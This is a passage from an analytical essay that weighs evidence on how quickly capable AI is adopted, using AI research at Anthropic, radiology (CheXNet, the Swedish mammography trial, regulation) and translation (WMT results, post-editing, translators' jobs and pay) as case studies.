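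Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisational change keeps adoption gradual, but in early 2026 agents were not yet good enough to test this properly. Epoch AI noted that AI had matched experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, with little visible effect on the economy. Firms could have been slow to adopt AI, but agents also still failed at some ordinary work. When one of Epoch's writers asked agents to publish a finished article on two websites, one struggled to copy the text and another invented the footnotes. Agents have improved quickly since then. Adoption should soon speed up if ability was the remaining obstacle, but stay gradual even as agents get much better if the obstacle was organisational change.

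### AI developers as their own customers

Lags should be shortest at AI companies, whose staff can use new models before the public and don't need to buy them. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

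Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This is only indirect evidence of the lag, but if AI sped up research this much within a year, Anthropic must have put new models to work within months.

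The speed-up for researchers may be much larger than the speed-up in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that progress also depends on compute for training and experiments, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that would take four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

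The estimate of doubled progress is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Even so, the assessment supports Davidson's narrower version of claim 4, that AI laboratories adopt their own AI with little delay. It gives less support to claim 1. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. AI was therefore speeding up research while people still did or directed the most important work. Davidson's feedback loops also depend on chip makers adopting AI quickly,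 but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

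## Radiology since AI began to match doctors at reading images

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The United States now has about 10 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

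Hinton's forecast combined claims 1 and 4, predicting that AI would cross a threshold at reading scans and that hospitals would soon stop paying people to read them. Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, and he distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was riskier because a US radiologist often spends five or six years in specialist training, so students who followed it in 2016 would not be working as radiologists now.

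In May 2025 Hinton withdrew part of the forecast, saying that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had erred because doctors order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, and because his picture of the job came from a former student who only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

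### One disease in 420 X-rays

A well-known case of AI matching radiologists came a year after Hinton's talk. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on about 100,000 chest X-rays, then had the network and four Stanford radiologists look for pneumonia in another 420. The test had no confirmed diagnoses, so the researchers scored the network and each radiologist on how well they agreed with the other four. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them scored 0.442.

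These scores are low. A reader would score 0.435 by finding 43.5 percent of the pneumonia cases a colleague identified, if the colleague agreed with 43.5 percent of the cases the reader identified. CheXNet agreed with the group of radiologists more closely than the average radiologist did, but members of the group often disagreed with one another.

All five readers saw only the front view, although up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and none of them saw the patient's history. CheXNet also had a much narrower task than a radiologist at work, who has to notice anything that is wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues extended it to 14 conditions, but if a tool were right 98 percent of the time on each condition, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all 14 right on only 75 percent of X-rays.

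Most later tools are just as narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 essay first published in Works in Progress, Mousa writes that most such tools detect one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

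About 60 percent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up a minority of US imaging. Mousa says this is partly because developers need many labelled examples of a scan to train a model on it. That counts against claims 2 and 3. Compute doesn't seem to have been the scarce input, since CheXNet can classify a scan in under a second on one consumer graphics processor.

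### At another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet, trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without it.

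| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed together | 0.931 |
| New X-rays from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| New X-rays from NIH only | 0.733 |
| X-rays from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mixed X-rays, ranked only by which hospital they came from | 0.861 |

The result in the last row explains the one in the first. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and about 1 percent of NIH's, and a network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, using the image alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore probably came from recognising the hospital. In Indiana the model did about as well as it did at either training hospital taken separately, though this figure is rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Models trained at a single hospital did lose accuracy when tested elsewhere. One trained at Mount Sinai scored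 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH.

Such losses are common. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81 percent did worse on outside data. For about a quarter of the 86, performance fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer tools seem to lose less accuracy at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median AUC loss of only about 0.03, but in just six studies. At its original site, one of the six tools, which detects neck fractures, gave false alarms for 6 percent of people without a fracture. In a group of older patients, that rose to 30 percent.

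Another of the six studies offers some support for claim 3, because compute made up for scans that the developers didn't have. Adding computer-generated lesions to the training data of a tool for multiple sclerosis raised its AUC at outside hospitals from 0.836 to 0.933.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence about AI in routine use comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI first sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and also helped the radiologists spot suspicious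 areas.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The gain in cancers found at screening is statistically significant. The trial's main outcome, in the third row, works out to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, or 12 percent fewer. That difference is not significant, because the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12 percent. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they did.

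Interim results had already shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Without AI, 100 women need 200 readings, two each. A 44 percent cut leaves 112, so about 88 of the women had one reader and 12 had two. A programme that already uses a single reader couldn't save work this way.

No group had AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist still added anything. If reading a mammogram is one task, the trial does count against claim 1, because AI made screening better and cheaper while a person still read every image. Someone who treats the second reading as a separate task could reply that AI automated it for most women.

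Computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older kind of software, shows why good laboratory results aren't enough. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, began paying radiologists extra to use it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. Yet Mousa describes a study in which clinics that adopted it performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while those without them caught 68 percent. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The extra payment helped spread a tool that didn't work, contrary to Claim 4's assumption that use follows ability.

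### More radiologists and more scans

Recent US figures all point to growing demand for radiologists. Except for the training places, which come from Mousa, they are the ones Quiroz-Gutierrez collected:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days |
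| Caseloads | Up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 |
| Training places | A record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% in a year |

The data on job postings come from a recruiting platform and the data on pay from a survey, so both are less reliable than an official count. Mousa puts average pay 48 percent above its 2015 level, but consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so pay rose by roughly a tenth after inflation.

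Some press stories about Hinton's forecast count workers other than radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, cites the forecast alongside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists take the images, while Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret them.

Even the right headcount is a poor test of the threshold assumption, because the four claims concern tasks. Employment could keep rising after AI took over all the reading, for either of the reasons Hinton gave. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI did all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, the number of scans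 would have to grow by 56 percent to keep the same staff busy.

Growth on that scale has happened before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and a study at Vancouver General found that radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, though faster scanners probably contributed too.

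A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If AI took over the reading, the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to fill the day of a radiologist who now spends 90 percent of it reading.

### Approval, liability and payment

Rising demand explains why radiologists still have jobs, but not why they still read the scans. They do so because AI tools are limited and US rules make it hard to have scans read without a doctor.

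The FDA requires makers of software that works alone to prove more than makers of software that assists a physician. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. Mousa adds that developers need new approval each time they retrain a model, so the tools on sale lag behind the best AI.

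Insurance is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some policies cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. A manufacturer can take on the risk itself. The maker of IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease without a doctor, reimburses clinics for the software's errors if they have followed the conditions on the label.

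Payment rules may matter most. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and so does Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In the insurer's calculation from earlier, this makes checking the AI cost nearly as much as doing the task by hand. A hospital can still use AI to save time on surrounding tasks. Rad AI, for example, sells software that writes the conclusions of reports, and its cofounder estimates that it saves a radiologist almost an hour per shift. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim larger gains in efficiency, but they also need a physician's final reading for Medicare to pay.

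How much automation these rules prevent depends on how good the AI already is, and the people who argue about that have money at stake. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals and has to pay their radiologists, thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes this claim to rebut it. Two US societies that represent radiologists had earlier asked the FDA to wait before creating any path for autonomous AI, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

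### Reports that no doctor has read

Europe has gone further, giving safety certificates to AI systems that issue final reports on some images with no doctor involved. Oxipit's ChestLink does this for chest X-rays (Oxipit, *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*). On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first such certificate for breast screening. Its AI can report a mammogram by itself if it classifies the image as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms.

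Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether AI can safely clear mammograms without a doctor checking them. Fewer than 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, so an AI that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The important measure is how many cancers are among the mammograms it clears. Suppose AI clears 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms, including 2 percent of the 670 from women with cancer. About 13 women with cancer would then get an all-clear that no doctor had checked. But radiologists also miss cancers. Standard double reading missed 26 percent of them in the Swedish trial.

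Vara's best-known study followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). But a radiologist was still responsible for every mammogram, so the study doesn't show how well the AI performs when it clears mammograms alone. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study tested a different mode from the one now certified. Vara will monitor each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other measures, and its system can return all images to radiologists if these measures move outside set limits.

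Driverless taxis spread similarly. Waymo's cars carried passengers on city streets for years before they did so on freeways. Claim 1 seems more plausible for the task of "clearing an obviously normal mammogram" than for "reading mammograms". But the AI also sorts the obviously normal mammograms from the rest, so the boundary of that task can move a little with each new model.

### AI that drafts the whole report

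Generative models may remove the oldest limit on these tools, which is that each looks for only one thing. They can process an entire image and write up what they find. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to two models that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a device but doesn't approve it.

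One specialised model, trained on 8 million pairs of X-rays and reports, has come close to radiologists' standard in writing reports. Reviewers accepted 70.5 percent of its reports without changes, compared with 73.3 percent of those by radiologists, according to HLTH (2026). An accepted report can still be wrong, but reviewers also wanted changes to more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports.

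Other models do much worse. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that a radiologist, Dr. Hong, compared four generative models on chest X-rays, one of them general-purpose. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28 to 67 percent, and the rate of hallucination, or invented content, ranged from 5 to 55 percent. Klenske covered a December 2025 debate on the same subject, where the chest radiologist Warren Gefter called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future".

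The evidence on general-purpose models is out of date. Reviewers preferred the specialised model's reports to those of GPT-4Vision, but GPT-4Vision dates from 2023 and is far behind the general-purpose models of late 2026. If current models can read scans as well as they write code, radiologists could soon no longer need a separate tool for each finding, nor would each developer have to collect its own labelled scans.

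### A threshold that depends on the country

Hinton's forecast failed by its own ten-year deadline, but the threshold behind it has mostly not been reached. In 2017, AI matched doctors on one small part of reading an X-ray, under test conditions. No AI has yet been shown to read the full range of scans in an ordinary hospital as reliably as a radiologist. A defender of the forecasting models can therefore fairly argue that radiology was not a case of capable AI going unused for ten years.

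That defence makes the threshold depend on where the AI is used. Under Davidson's definition, AI can "readily perform" a task only if organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year. A European screening programme may now be able to do that with Vara's AI, if its own rules allow. A US hospital can't do it for patients on Medicare, because the hospital has no power to change who must do the final reading. The same model, trained with the same compute, would be above the threshold in one place and below it in the other, so no single level of effective compute can be the threshold for both.

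The next few years should help show which explanation is right. If European programmes let AI clear mammograms alone while US hospitals don't, the rules were the main obstacle, which counts against claim 4. If European programmes don't allow it either, doubts about the AI itself are the more likely reason.

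## Translation since the arrival of neural machine translation

Translation should suit the threshold assumption better than radiology does. The work is digital, the web is full of human-translated texts, and few laws restrict who may sell a translation. Neural machine translation, in which a neural network learns from texts paired with their translations, began replacing older methods around 2016. According to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Google was using the network design behind ChatGPT for translation in 2017, so translators had been competing with AI for more than five years before most office workers began to.

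### The 2018 claim of parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference in quality. They found no such difference when bilingual raters scored the machine's and the professionals' translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. They warned that the system still made mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other subjects or languages, especially where training data were scarce.

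Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, re-evaluated the same translations by hiring professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. The table shows how often those who had a preference chose the human version.

| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
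|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | 46% | 58% |
| Which is better English? | 62% | 69% |

Only the 46 percent result could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could be inconsistent in ways that nobody rating single sentences would notice. In one six-sentence article, it called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

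A defender of claim 1 could reply that AI had crossed the threshold for sentences but not for articles. Clients pay for whole documents, and for some of the time since 2018 AI still couldn't translate those well enough, so that time doesn't count as deployment lag.

### How good machine translation is now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2025 it had them translate whole documents, chosen partly for their difficulty. In most languages, professional translators marked the errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and at least matched the human translation in 10 of those. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had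 them.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best AI |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The human translators were professionals, but nobody had checked their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would. Even the best system in each language often scored below 90 on individual passages.

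Results also varied by type of text. In seven of the pairs where AI came first, the top scores averaged about 96 for literary texts, 90 for news and for social media, and 84 for speech, where errors in the automatic transcripts probably lowered most systems' scores. The high literary score is little evidence of how well AI translates novels, because the English text was an amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and raters who are asked to mark errors may not penalise a flat style.

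These results also count against claim 2, that one compute scale orders all tasks. Gemini beat Cohere's Command A by 12 points in Czech but lost to it by 13 points in Egyptian Arabic. With a pass mark of 80 for Czech and 70 for Arabic, Gemini would pass only Czech and Command A only Arabic, which can't happen if the two tasks have a fixed order.

WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations in its test would be machine translations that either people had corrected (post-edited) or software had selected and reviewed. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked post-edited translations 1.3 on average, the best of any entry, and translations that people wrote from scratch 13.3. If human raters agree, people still improve AI's drafts, even though AI now translates better than people working alone.

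Automatic judges can be wrong. In 2025 they ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, and human raters then placed it well below the leaders in several languages. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports high automatic scores for current models on the 2026 test. The highest score, 92.6 out of 100, went to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two judges.

Tencent's analysis of errors is more informative. Its previous model made at least one accuracy error in 56 percent of 5,000 samples of real-world text, and left something out or added something in 21 percent. The new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent. Tencent also extended the model from 38 languages to 102. For 64 less common languages paired with Chinese, its score rose from 64 to 92, although the model was no larger. This suggests that training data had limited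 performance in those languages, contrary to claim 3, though Tencent may also have used more training compute.

AI models are still weak at specialist vocabulary. In a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts, they followed experts' terminology much less well than human experts did, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026).

### From translating to correcting

Many agencies now send translators a machine's draft to correct, which is called post-editing, and pay them less than they would for translating from scratch. The FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a large subtitling agency that cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported that agencies had cut rates per word by about half.

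At $1.50 a minute, a subtitler has to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same hourly pay as before. If a minute of video takes ten minutes to translate from scratch and five to post-edit, AI doubles the subtitler's productivity, but hourly pay falls from $30 to $18. Some translators doubt that they save even that much time. One who works between English and Chinese told the newspaper that checking a draft thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating.

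Clients may not notice if a hurried translator misses errors. Tencent asked ten annotators who had studied English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English. When experts preferred one translation of a text to another, the annotators agreed with them only 55 percent of the time on average. A client who can't read one of the languages is even less able to judge a translation, which gives agencies a reason to compete on price.

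*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) covers a talk by Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, who quoted figures from China's 2026 industry report. Firms deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks using technology alone and about 40 percent using post-editing, and 99.1 percent of professional translators work with AI in some way. Peng added that no reputable publisher prints raw machine translation.

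The share of translation done without a translator may be growing elsewhere too. The FT reports that more companies are dropping post-editing, in which a translator checks the machine's version, because they are satisfied with the unedited text.

### Jobs, pay and new translators

An occupation can keep its headcount while its members lose hours, income or a way in for beginners, so each needs a separate measure.

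| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' and interpreters' share of US jobs | Almost 20% below its peak | FT |
| Typical pay of US translators | Now consistently below the average for all jobs, for the first time | FT |
| New translation projects on large online marketplaces | Down almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release | FT |
| People working in translation in China | About 6.87 million, up 0.9% a year | 樊 |
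| Output of China's translation industry | Fell in 2025 | 樊 |

The US job figures cover employees, not freelancers, who probably fared worse. The marketplace figure counts projects, so it doesn't measure how long they took or how much they paid. The Chinese output figure, which fell, excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so people there may be buying more translation than before.

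The best evidence that machine translation caused some of the decline in the United States comes from Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*. Their underlying study compared 695 local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. They measured use by local interest in Google Translate, according to an essay published by Convoco. Each extra percentage point of use lowered growth in translator employment by about 0.7 percentage points, and they estimated that the United States would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023.

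Areas that took up Google Translate quickly could have differed in other ways, such as immigration or trade. To reduce that problem, Llanos-Paredes and Frey repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect translators' jobs only through its effect on the use of Google Translate. The relationship remained negative.

The timing fits claim 1 poorly. Growth in US translator jobs slowed to a very low rate around 2010, and translators' relative pay began to fall at about the same time. Machine translation was then much worse than a professional's work, so under claim 1 it should have had no effect. A defender can answer that the early tools took over an easier task with a lower threshold, which was giving readers the gist of a text.

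Cheaper translation probably led people to translate more. According to Convoco, the US industry's revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, but after inflation it fell by about 6 percent. If the real price per word fell by 20 percent over that period, the industry translated about 17 percent more text, not counting what people translated for free with Google.

Beginners' prospects are less clear. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) profiles four Chinese translators. They say written work that once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now usually pays 150 to 200 or less. Newcomers used to learn on cheap, simple jobs, but AI now does many of those, and clients want experienced people for the rest. The FT instead reports that experienced translators refuse post-editing and less skilled people replace them, which fits Gans's prediction for jobs that lose their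 most expert task. Both accounts rest on interviews, and both could be true in different markets.

Medical work has held up better for at least one of the four, who runs a small agency. She can charge up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end medical interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017. The pandemic halved her agency's income before ChatGPT existed, and that income is still slightly below its pre-pandemic level.

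Interpreters, who translate speech, can also keep their jobs but face worse working conditions. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, reports that staff at the US company LanguageLine Solutions face heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. Some such problems have other causes. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), written by a doctoral researcher, describes low pay and insecurity among interpreters in British public services and examines the role of outsourcing.

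### Gradual help or a late switch

On one reading, AI has augmented translators gradually. As its drafts improved over many years, translators spent less time on each text, and employers needed fewer translators for the same amount of work. The large share of post-edited work in China and the high rank of post-edited translations in 2026 support this reading. So does the experience of a freelancer in The Washington Post's *AI is taking on live translations* (2025), who had seen demand decline steadily over five years.

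On the other reading, translation is many tasks with different thresholds, and firms were slow to act as AI crossed them. Errors matter less in a hotel's reply to a guest than in a contract, so firms hand the replies to AI sooner. The 30 percent of Chinese work that firms deliver without a translator supports this reading, and so do the companies that have stopped paying for post-editing. AI also outperforms human translators in many language pairs, which suggests that people still do some of the work only because firms have been slow to automate it.

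The graded reading fits better so far. At the two growth rates mentioned earlier, effective compute rose by four to eight orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2026. That is at least as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole effective FLOP gap, yet people still correct a large part of the output in this one occupation. But averages over all translation can hide sharp switches for particular kinds of text. Agencies could check their order records for such switches. Claim 1 would hold for product manuals, for example, if they went from human translation to raw machine output within a year, but not if they spent most of a decade in post-editing.

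Radiologists' numbers and pay rose over the same period, and the rules requiring a doctor's final reading are only one reason for the difference. Most radiology tools look for a single finding, while a translation model produces the whole text a client ordered. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, whereas producing the text is most of a translator's. And a client who only wants to understand an email can do without a translator, but few patients can do without a radiologist. The comparison shows that AI can weaken an occupation faster when it produces the finished product and buyers are free to accept it. Rules aren't the only thing that keeps people involved, however, since few laws require anyone to check a translation and agencies still pay people to do it.
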